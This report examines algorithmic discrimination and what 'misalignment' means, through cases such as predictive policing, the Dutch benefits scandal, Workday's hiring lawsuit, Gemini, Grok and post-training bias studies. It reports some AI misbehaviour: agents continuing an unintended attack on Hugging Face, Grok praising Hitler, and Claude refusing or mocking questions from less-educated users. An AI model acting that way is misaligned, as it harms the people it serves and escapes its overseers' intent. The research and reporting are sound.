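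In the first week, 500 patrols make 50 arrests in A and 500 make 55 in B. The software therefore sends 524 patrols to B in the second week and 476 to A. If s is B's share of the patrols in one week, its share in the next is

s′ = 0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

so the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by 10% every week.

| Week | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Arrests in A | Arrests in B |
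|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

After a year, the records make B look a hundred times as criminal as A. Somebody who commits a crime in B in week 26 is about 11 times as likely to be caught as somebody who commits the same crime in A. If most of B's residents belong to an ethnic minority, the city is discriminating against them, even though the software has no information about ethnicity. The software also passes an obvious test of accuracy, because in week 26 it expects 92% of arrests to happen in B, and 92% do.

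In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved a similar result with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each area. Each day the department draws a ball, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100% with probability 1.

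That result may take a very long time to appear, because the urn keeps every old record and new ones change the balance slowly. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share will have reached only about 61% by the time A has 10,000 balls. The weekly loop runs away much faster because its software uses only the last week's records. Real departments also receive reports from residents, which depend less on where the patrols are. The mathematics shows that the loop can happen, but finding out how far it has distorted policing in any actual city requires data.

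The department could stop the loop by dividing arrests by patrols, which gives 10% for A and 11% for B every week. An engineer might fairly call this a specification failure, because the software should have estimated crime per patrol but was given a count of arrests. But the engineer can only see the mistake by knowing what the department does with the predictions, because the list of arrests alone doesn't show how many officers were on patrol.

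The feedback loop in the policing example distorts the records without changing people's behaviour, but other loops can change behaviour too. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sentencing software that is biased against a group. Members of that group serve longer sentences, which may make it harder for them to rejoin society and lead more of them to reoffend. The next model would then learn a higher base rate for the group. This rate would be accurate, but the first model would have helped cause it. This weakens the defence that a model only reflects an unequal society, since earlier models would have caused some of the inequality.

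### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without being told why those scores were high.

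Policy determined what happened next. If officials found a mistake, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare bill, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. It believed the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed until October 2019. The authority classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them ordinary payment plans. It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency, a decision that required no model. Tens of thousands of families suffered, many with immigrant backgrounds, and the government resigned in January 2021.

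A simplified example separates the effect of the score from the effect of the repayment rule. Suppose the authority pays €10,000 to each of 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch families, and 100 families in each group make a mistake worth €200. The model sends 5% of the Dutch and 20% of the non-Dutch files to an official, whether or not they contain a mistake.

| | Dutch families | Non-Dutch families |
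|---|---|---|
| Families whose mistake an official finds | 5 | 20 |
| Total repaid if the authority reclaims only the mistake | €1,000 | €4,000 |
| Total repaid if it reclaims the whole benefit | €50,000 | €200,000 |

The model makes non-Dutch families four times as likely to face a demand, and the repayment rule makes each demand 50 times as large. Random checks under the same rule would ruin equal numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch families. A proportionate rule would not stop the model from discriminating against non-Dutch families, but a demand for €200 would bankrupt hardly anyone.

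The model's share of the harm also began with a human decision, because the tax authority included nationality among the model's indicators. Officials also used nationality outside the model when they looked for organized fraud. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that these uses were unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The scandal is strong evidence for the institutional view. Even if an alignment researcher had removed nationality from the model, parents with a missing signature would still have needed a court willing to overrule the tax authority.

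### Mobley v. Workday

Responsibility is harder to assign when one organization makes the software and another uses it. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's personnel software, and some of its tools score job applications or compare CVs with job adverts. Derek Mobley says companies using these tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, and other applicants later joined him.

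Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was not the employer making the decisions, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let the case continue. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they had delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to its software. Under this reasoning, a spreadsheet maker would not be liable as an agent, because a spreadsheet only applies criteria that the employer has chosen. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

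In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim under the federal age discrimination law. She said the critical issue was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on them, and that common evidence could settle this regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must answer claims under California law because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that it took part in the misconduct from its headquarters there (Miller 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*).

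On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. Workday argues that every customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools evaluated most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The plaintiffs argue that Workday's products apply common screening logic across employers, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin plans to hear arguments on the class action in March. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

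Workday's defence resembles the sociotechnical argument from Selbst and colleagues that a tool's effects depend on who uses it and how. The company uses this argument to try to keep applicants from suing together, so the plaintiffs have to argue that something in the software stays the same wherever employers use it. Researchers who attribute discrimination to deployment usually want to make companies more accountable, but here the argument could leave each applicant to sue alone.

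It could also make discrimination harder to detect. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of younger applicants and 45% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 100 applicants from each group would expect 50 and 45 recommendations, a gap that could easily be chance. Over 500 such employers, the totals would be about 25,000 and 22,500, which chance could not explain. Finding the pattern requires comparing results across employers, and Workday is much better placed to do that than any of its customers. But if customers do configure the tools in very different ways, the combined figure would mix many different systems and might not describe any of them.

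### Whether "misalignment" hides who is responsible

Some critics object to the word "misalignment" because it makes a company's decision sound like a fault in a machine. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, examine loaded terms on both sides of the argument over AI risk. They consider it euphemistic to describe biased decisions about a person's job, credit score or criminal record as a mere "misalignment".

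Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, suspect that the word "alignment" also serves companies' interests. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values. Citing a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, they argue that alignment's technical focus, together with the idea of "misaligned" AI as a threat to human survival, helps those who develop and deploy AI evade accountability. A writer in The Conversation similarly complained that talk of alignment presents AI companies as guardians protecting users from rogue AI, when the same companies may be building harmful systems.

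The charge is plausible, since "the model was misaligned" mentions no people. "The manufacturer trained the model to predict cost because cost was easy to measure" describes the hospital case more fully and identifies the company a regulator should contact. But the companies in the best-documented disputes have used other defenses. UnitedHealth said that its model was highly predictive of cost, and Workday says that its customers make the decisions and that its tools consider only qualifications. Neither said that its model had gone wrong, perhaps because that would be an admission. Smart and colleagues studied research papers, which can show how researchers use a word but not whether the word has helped a company avoid liability.

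The word "misalignment" can also draw attention to the people responsible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace misalignment to the reward function, which somebody wrote. Osoba and colleagues apply "value alignment" to entire institutions, such as a criminal justice system, so a police department with perfectly fair software could still be misaligned. The word becomes an excuse when a company blames misalignment without explaining who chose the target, who tested the system and who decided to use it.

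### Why institutions need to know how models behave

The institutional view has trouble with organizations that do not know what they are choosing. The second clinic knows it is double-booking people, but an employer who buys hiring software usually can't tell whether it ranks women lower and may have only the vendor's promise to rely on. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give access to its archives because the company claimed its training method made them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

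Testing for accuracy would not solve the employer's problem, because equally accurate models can stereotype very differently, as D'Amour and colleagues' 100 language models did. Two employers could use two of those models on similar applicants under identical rules and discriminate to different degrees. A researcher would have to look at the models to explain the difference, because the two institutions would be otherwise identical.

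Smart and colleagues cite a possible answer from Guest, who argues that designers do know how their models work, because they built them, and that claiming ignorance is a form of mysticism. Guest is right about the design, since developers know how many connections a model has and what calculation each one performs. But D'Amour and colleagues knew this about their 100 models and still had to test each one to find out how much it stereotyped.

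Ignorance does not excuse an institution that could have run such a test. Uber knew that its car would sometimes fail, which is why it needed to supervise the operator. An employer that uses a model to reject people without checking how it treats them has also made a choice, and the law may hold the employer responsible, whether or not the vendor is too. Audits and impact assessments exist partly to keep institutions from claiming ignorance, but they work only if somebody can measure what the model does.

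The applicants suing Workday face that problem now. The court can decide whether a vendor is legally responsible for how its software treats people over 40. To show that the software treats older applicants worse, the plaintiffs will need evidence of how it scored older and younger people with similar qualifications.

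## Whose intentions decide whether a biased system is misaligned

Suppose the applicants suing Workday prove that its software ranks people over 40 below equally qualified younger people. A court could then rule on whether this is legal, but that wouldn't settle whether the software is misaligned. Some employers may want a young workforce, and for them the software would be working as intended. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about whether to call it misaligned.

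A system is misaligned by the narrow standard when it departs from what its developer or user intended, and by the broad standard when it violates the values of the society around it, whatever its developer or user intended.

### A tool that excludes people on purpose

A landlord with 500 flats pays a developer to build a model that ranks prospective tenants and puts everyone with a foreign surname at the bottom of the list. The model does this without error. It is aligned by the narrow standard but badly misaligned by the broad one, an example of what Gabriel and Ghazavi call social value misalignment. The table compares this case with three variations.

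| What the landlord wants | What the model does | Narrow standard | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign surnames | Puts foreign surnames last | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Tenants who pay the rent | Puts foreign surnames last | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| No foreign surnames | Ranks people by their payment record | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Tenants who pay the rent | Ranks people by their payment record | Aligned | Aligned |

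Someone who objects to unequal outcomes might dispute the last two entries in the final column, because payment records reflect who has money. Amazon's recruiting tool belongs in the second row, because the company noticed the penalty on the word "women's" and tried to remove it. A tool like that counts as misaligned by both standards, so people who study accidental bias can work for years without noticing that they mean different things by "misaligned".

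The narrow standard usefully separates two dangers. The landlord's model is dangerous because of the landlord, whom existing law can deal with, whereas a system that ignores its owners is dangerous whoever owns it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) observes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, follow this standard. They count unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm. METR accordingly called the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face a "misalignment incident", because the agents recognized that nobody had intended the attack and carried on.

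The drawback is that a better-aligned system, in this sense, serves a prejudiced landlord as faithfully as a fair one. Fairness researchers have good reason to think that a definition under which a discriminatory tool counts as "aligned" leaves out the people it discriminates against.

The narrow standard is also ambiguous, because the developer and the user may want different things. If the landlord asks a general-purpose chatbot to sort his applicants by surname and it refuses, as its developer trained it to, the chatbot is aligned with the developer but misaligned with the landlord.

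### LaCroix's three axes

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes this relativity part of the definition of misalignment. It starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An alignment problem can arise whenever their objectives differ or one knows something the other does not. Misalignment can therefore vary with the parties' objectives, the information each has, and who counts as the principal.

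- Objectives: how well the system's formal goal captures what the principal wants. The hospital algorithm failed here, because it predicted cost when the hospital wanted to find sick people.
- Information: how well people can observe, understand and check what the system does. An employer who sincerely wants to hire fairly, but cannot see that the software ranks women lower, has a problem on this axis.
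- Principals: whose interests count. The landlord's model has exactly the goal he wanted and he knows what it does, so all of its misalignment is on this axis.

LaCroix divides the principals into "shareholders", meaning everyone who makes, deploys, regulates or uses a system, and "stakeholders", the people it affects. He expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups do not overlap, as with a landlord and the families he turns away.

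Improving a system on one axis can make it worse on the others. For example, consulting more groups about a system's purpose makes that purpose harder to write down as a formula. In predictive policing, problems on all three axes reinforce each other. The objective is based on arrests, a poor proxy for crime, and residents of heavily patrolled areas cannot inspect or correct the model. In practice nobody treats these residents as principals, although they bear most of the consequences.

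On LaCroix's account, it makes little sense to call a biased system misaligned without asking whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He thinks alignment gets worse as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its target was precise and few people had conflicting interests in it. A chatbot that both ranks tenants and writes school reports has neither advantage. LaCroix offers this as a hypothesis and supports it with examples rather than measurements.

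He concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. Regulators can restrict which goals a system may pursue, auditors can spread information that developers would otherwise keep to themselves, and public consultation can give affected people a say in whose interests come first.

One of his arguments goes too far. He claims that for sufficiently complex goals nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, because anyone who could reliably measure the gap between proxy and goal could use that measure to build a better proxy. But Obermeyer and colleagues did roughly that with the hospital algorithm. They measured the gap and then suggested a better target, even though health is not a simple goal. The argument is more convincing for hiring, where employers have no comparable measure for the people they rejected.

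The framework also doesn't determine which principal should prevail. It describes the landlord's model as aligned with him and misaligned with his applicants, and defenders of either standard could accept that description. To condemn the model, one has to add that the applicants' claim is stronger. LaCroix leaves such conflicts to institutions. Many countries settled this one by forbidding landlords to reject tenants for their ethnic origin, long before landlords used software to screen them.

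### A target fixed in advance

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, objects to the broad standard for a different reason. If people take a harmful result as proof of misalignment, he argues, the word risks becoming "a catch-all explanation for failure" that nobody can test. He draws a comparison with negligence law, where a court judges an action by what somebody could have known at the time. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers would have been delighted. If Transformers later did great harm, the system would become misaligned in retrospect under a standard based only on consequences, although nothing about it had changed.

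Harm and misalignment do not always occur together in discrimination cases. Double-booking made Black patients wait longer although the clinic's software was accurate, and Amazon's tool kept no woman from being hired if recruiters ignored its ratings.

The narrow standard also needs a fixed target. Großmann points out that a person's "intention" can mean the literal instruction, the goal behind it, the consequence they expected or an outcome they would have approved of. A company facing a lawsuit can choose any of these meanings and call almost any embarrassing result unintended.

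His objection is weaker against discrimination than against most harms, because legislators wrote down much of the target in advance. Calling the landlord's model misaligned with housing discrimination law doesn't rely on hindsight. The objection is stronger where the norm itself is in dispute. If an American employer's tool rejects more Black applicants than white ones, officials may judge the employer by one reading of the statute this year and another the next. Großmann's condition makes a claim of misalignment testable, but it doesn't make the target fair, since a target fixed in advance can still be wicked, as the landlord's was.

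Großmann uses debiasing as a small example of how hard it is to specify a target. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues edited word embeddings to remove the association between "receptionist" and women but keep the one between "queen" and women. Most people would agree with both decisions, but somebody had to make them, and other words are harder. "Midwife" doesn't mean a woman, yet nearly all midwives are women. Removing that association makes the model worse at predicting text, but keeping it may lead to a male midwife being denied an interview. Researchers must also decide which groups to protect, which words to treat as neutral and how to measure the remaining bias. Disagreements about values therefore arise even over the list of words an engineer has to write, well before anyone asks about the values of humanity.

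The target can also change, and the system may help change it. If image software shows mostly men when people ask for a chief executive, its users may come to expect men, and the software will then match their expectations better than before. Großmann calls this performative target shift. He describes it as a general risk and does not measure it for gender stereotypes.

### Gemini, Grok and a convenient bias

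In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers and other historically inaccurate images. Google stopped it from generating images of people while it worked on a fix, as TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reports. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

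Under the narrow standard, the verdict depends on which meaning of intention we choose. Gemini was aligned with the instruction, because it followed its tuning, but misaligned with the goal behind it, which was to make pictures that people of all backgrounds would find useful. To apply Großmann's condition, we can ask what Google would have said a month earlier if someone had shown it a picture of a Black George Washington. It would surely have called the picture a mistake. In the terms used for reward functions, this was a fairly ordinary specification failure.

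Under the broad standard, almost everyone agreed that the historical pictures were wrong, but they disagreed about why. Some people objected to the inaccuracy and others to what they saw as hostility to white people. They would not have agreed about a request for ten pictures of a doctor. In a country where 40% of doctors are women, a model that reflected that share would draw four women, a model that gave the sexes equal shares would draw five, and a model that exaggerated the imbalance, as Zhao and colleagues' did, might draw two. Few people would defend two, but no fact could settle whether four or five is right.

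In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Unlike Google, xAI had promoted its chatbot as an alternative to politically correct chatbots, and in published instructions it had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. The company apologized and blamed a change in the code around the model that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts for about 16 hours.

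If we believe xAI, Grok's posts praising Hitler fail both standards. Sceptics could check the instructions themselves, because they were already public. The posts broke the written rule that claims be well substantiated. But the change that xAI blamed had also added instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, and Grok obeyed those. If a developer gives a system two conflicting instructions, the system will be misaligned with one of them whatever it does.

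The companies' motives matter most in a case where none of them has apologized. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that language models screening CVs sometimes favoured Black and female applicants over white and male ones. A commenter on their post suggested that this might suit the companies that make the models, because a model that slightly favours minority applicants is unlikely to cause a scandal by discriminating against them, and nobody will ask about race if the model never mentions it in its reasoning. The commenter did not think the companies had planned this, but thought they had little reason to change it. Someone else replied that many countries ban employers from discriminating in either direction, so companies selling to employers would do better to make their models unbiased.

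Under the narrow standard, a company's models are aligned if it wanted this safety margin and misaligned if it wanted equal treatment, even though their answers are the same. If the company neither wanted the bias nor minds it, it is unclear whether the models are aligned under that standard. The broad standard doesn't depend on hidden motives, but applying it raises the disputed question of whether favouring a disadvantaged group is ever justified.

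### Whether a published document can supply the target

Some companies now publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in 2026. The 2023 constitution included a rule to prefer the response that was least racist and sexist. With a rule like that, outsiders do not have to guess the company's motives. A model that marks applicants down for their race breaks the rule, even if the result suits the company.

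Researchers have already used such a document as a fixed standard. Großmann describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built teams of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution and scored their work against the constitution's ethical principles. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but did worse on the ethical principles, a result that people could check whether or not they agree with the constitution.

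A published document gives better evidence of a developer's intentions, but they are still the developer's intentions, and the landlord could publish a constitution too. General wording also leaves the hardest choices open. Google's 2018 AI principles included a promise to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Both the engineers who tuned Gemini to show a range of people and the people who complained about the result could have cited that promise. A rule against discrimination does not settle whether an engineer should equalize selection rates or error rates when the two conflict. Großmann concludes that written principles shift the alignment problem to the specification.

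One answer is to let a fair procedure choose the principles. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed this in 2025, and Großmann and LaCroix both take the proposal seriously. Großmann replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a procedure fair. LaCroix thinks a good procedure could reduce conflict over whose interests count but would not repair a bad proxy or let outsiders see what a model does.

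### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's posts, Donald Trump signed an executive order on the language models that the US government buys. At the signing he attacked "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI" (Federal Register, 2025). It gives three examples, none of them Grok, and the first is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings.

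The order's list of what counts as DEI, quoted in the explainer *AI Meets DEI*, includes discrimination by race or sex, which fairness researchers also oppose. It also includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many of those researchers use to explain why models discriminate. An engineer who removes the association between "receptionist" and women is correcting a bias by Bolukbasi's standards, but a federal official could plausibly classify the same edit as manipulation.

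Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral, which means that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The neutrality requirement therefore depends on the developer's intention. Google's deliberate tuning of Gemini might have violated it, but an unplanned preference for some applicants probably would not. The rules lapse after two years unless the budget director extends them.

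Critics saw two ways the target could shift. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute in New York, predicted that the order would promote censorship because each agency would award contracts based on its own definition of neutrality. Hickok (2026) objected that Vought's rules let vendors evaluate themselves.

By October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, and the Pentagon had settled on different wording. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticized the GSA's draft contract clause, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgments, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to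 have their models answer factually. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that phrase means different things to different people (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance the same month and kept both of Vought's principles. Its contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

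The argument over motives has continued in an exchange that did not address what a model should do when it ranks a CV. On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance said that the makers of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, were extremely progressive and "will embed their worldview into every search". The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* replied that there was no evidence for this and that Musk was the one caught changing his chatbot's answers to suit his politics.

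Companies have responded by publishing their own tests, OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic a month later. Anthropic gave models pairs of requests that took opposite sides of a political issue and had a Claude model judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Vought's rules mention paired prompts as evidence that agencies may ask vendors for.

Anyone can repeat this test without knowing what the developer intended, but someone has to decide which pairs of requests deserve equal treatment. Requests to argue for higher and for lower taxes plainly do, but requests to argue that vaccines do and don't cause autism do not. A model that helped equally with both vaccine requests would be balanced at the expense of truth, Vought's other principle. The test also compares how a model treats opinions, not people, so a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still rank two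 otherwise identical CVs differently because of the names on them.

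## What post-training does to discrimination in language models

Developers who want a model to treat applicants equally, whatever names are on their CVs, do much of that work in post-training. By then the model has learned from raw text, some of it prejudiced. Post-training might remove the prejudice, or only teach the model to stop expressing it. It might also create a new bias. If models simply reflect an unequal society, any bias that survives post-training should hurt the groups that are already disadvantaged.

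### Hostility towards other groups

People tend to favour their own group and distrust others, even when the groups are arbitrary. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 language models for this bias in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had the models write sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and a separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In the 56 models that could continue a bare phrase, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In samples of the web text that developers use for training, the figures were 68% and 70%.

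Post-training mostly weakened the models' tendency to favor "us" over "them". Models tuned to follow instructions were less hostile to "them" than their untuned counterparts, and models tuned on human preferences were also less partial to "us". But the preference-tuned models received a longer prompt that included some surrounding web text, and the few models that could handle both prompts scored differently on each. Part of their improvement may therefore come from the different prompt.

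Further training can also make a model more biased, depending on the training text. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three families of models on social media posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher after "They are" than after "We are". After fine-tuning, the odds were 550% higher. When the researchers first deleted the flattering "We are" sentences and the hostile "They are" sentences from the posts, a small version of GPT-2 ended up about as biased as before fine-tuning, or less so. The test doesn't show how a model would treat a particular group of people, because "they" could be anyone.

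### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for prejudice that appears without any mention of race. They used tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". They put each tweet t into a prompt v(t), such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", and measured

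P(x | v(t))

which is the probability that the model continues with the word x. If "lazy" is four times as likely after the dialect version as after the standard one, the model associates the dialect with laziness. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are all old by now, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through training on human feedback.

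The adjectives that the models associated with the dialect were more negative than the ones Americans chose for African Americans in a 1933 survey. The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. When the researchers told them that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers. No real court would decide a case this way, but some companies do use software to analyze applicants' social media posts.

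Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what that feedback changes. They scored the adjectives each model chose on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the model was judging | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of the dialect, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

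The model's stated opinion of African Americans improved a great deal, but its judgement of people who write in the dialect hardly changed, and that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). This is a clear case of covert bias. The comparison does not support the paper's occasional claim that models trained with human feedback are more covertly prejudiced. Human feedback widened the gap between the model's stated opinion and its judgement by improving only the stated opinion. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

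Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to what people notice. Most people recognize an openly racist statement, so developers filter such statements out and raters mark them down. Few people notice prejudice against a dialect, and common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. On this account, developers rewarded models for avoiding racist statements and expected them to learn to disregard race, but the models did not generalize that far.

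Larger models process the dialect better but were more covertly prejudiced, so the prejudice does not come from failing to understand the tweets. A general bias against non-standard writing does not explain it either, because texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern.

### Models that pass the direct tests

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 several standard bias tests. In one test, the model had to answer questions about two people without enough information to decide, and it correctly said so 98% of the time.

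They then adapted a test that psychologists use on people who sincerely reject prejudice. The model gets a list of words and has to write one of two labels next to each. For school subjects and the labels "girl" and "boy", the score is

bias = (share of the "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of the "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. In a typical answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" next to five sciences and two humanities, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

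Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The models' decisions were also biased, though less strongly. For example, when GPT-4 had to recommend one of two invented candidates for a secretary's job and the other for an executive post, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary's job. The models declined to make these kinds of decisions only about a fifth of the time.

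All eight models had already gone through post-training, so the study cannot show whether post-training caused the stereotypes or left them in place. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a model before and after post-training. The model became less biased on direct questions, but on the word test the share of answers biased against "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random labelling would give 50%.

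Those figures may overstate how much post-training worsens hidden racism, because "black" and "white" are also colours. *Aligned but Blind* concludes that, where the words are ambiguous, post-training leads the model to treat them as colours rather than races. When the prompts used names associated with each race, the post-trained models were biased in only 38.5% of cases. Bai and colleagues also found a weaker effect with African names than with the word "black". The largest scores on this test may therefore reflect associations with words for darkness more than associations with Black people, although the colour explanation does not account for GPT-4's recommendations for the secretary's job.

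*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word test with models reasoning before they answered, and found less bias in some settings. One possible reason is that dividing school subjects between "boy" and "girl" makes the stereotype much easier to spot than a name at the top of a CV does, so a model that reasons can correct for it.

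### Worse answers for less educated users

Chatbots can also discriminate against the people who use them. A team at MIT led by Elinor Poole-Dayan tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama on science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. They added a short biography of the user to each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), they report that all the models answered less accurately for users with less education or weaker English, and least accurately for users with both.

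Claude also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when the question came without a biography, according to Aletihad. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of refusals to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of refusals to highly educated ones. Some refusals imitated broken English. Claude declined to explain topics such as anatomy to some of these less educated users, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

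The researchers suspect post-training is the cause. Raters may prefer answers that agree with what a user seems to believe, or training meant to prevent misinformation may teach a model to withhold facts from people who seem likely to misunderstand them. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not test the models as they were before post-training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared models before and after they were tuned to follow instructions, although it measured how expert and how difficult the answers were, not whether they were right. Tuning made the answers more expert but hardly changed which groups got the more expert ones. The differences in reading level by age and education grew significantly.

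A model that simplifies its answers to suit the reader is useful, like a teacher who leaves out most of the chemistry when explaining photosynthesis to a ten-year-old. Adapting to the reader becomes discrimination when the model gives a wrong answer, or none, to a person who could have understood the right one.

### CVs with the names changed

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They took 111 real CVs from people in information technology and varied the names and pronouns so that the same applicant could appear to be Black or white, male or female. They told a model it was screening candidates and asked whether to interview the applicant. They also added one of four warnings against discrimination. One of these explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well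 as harming them.

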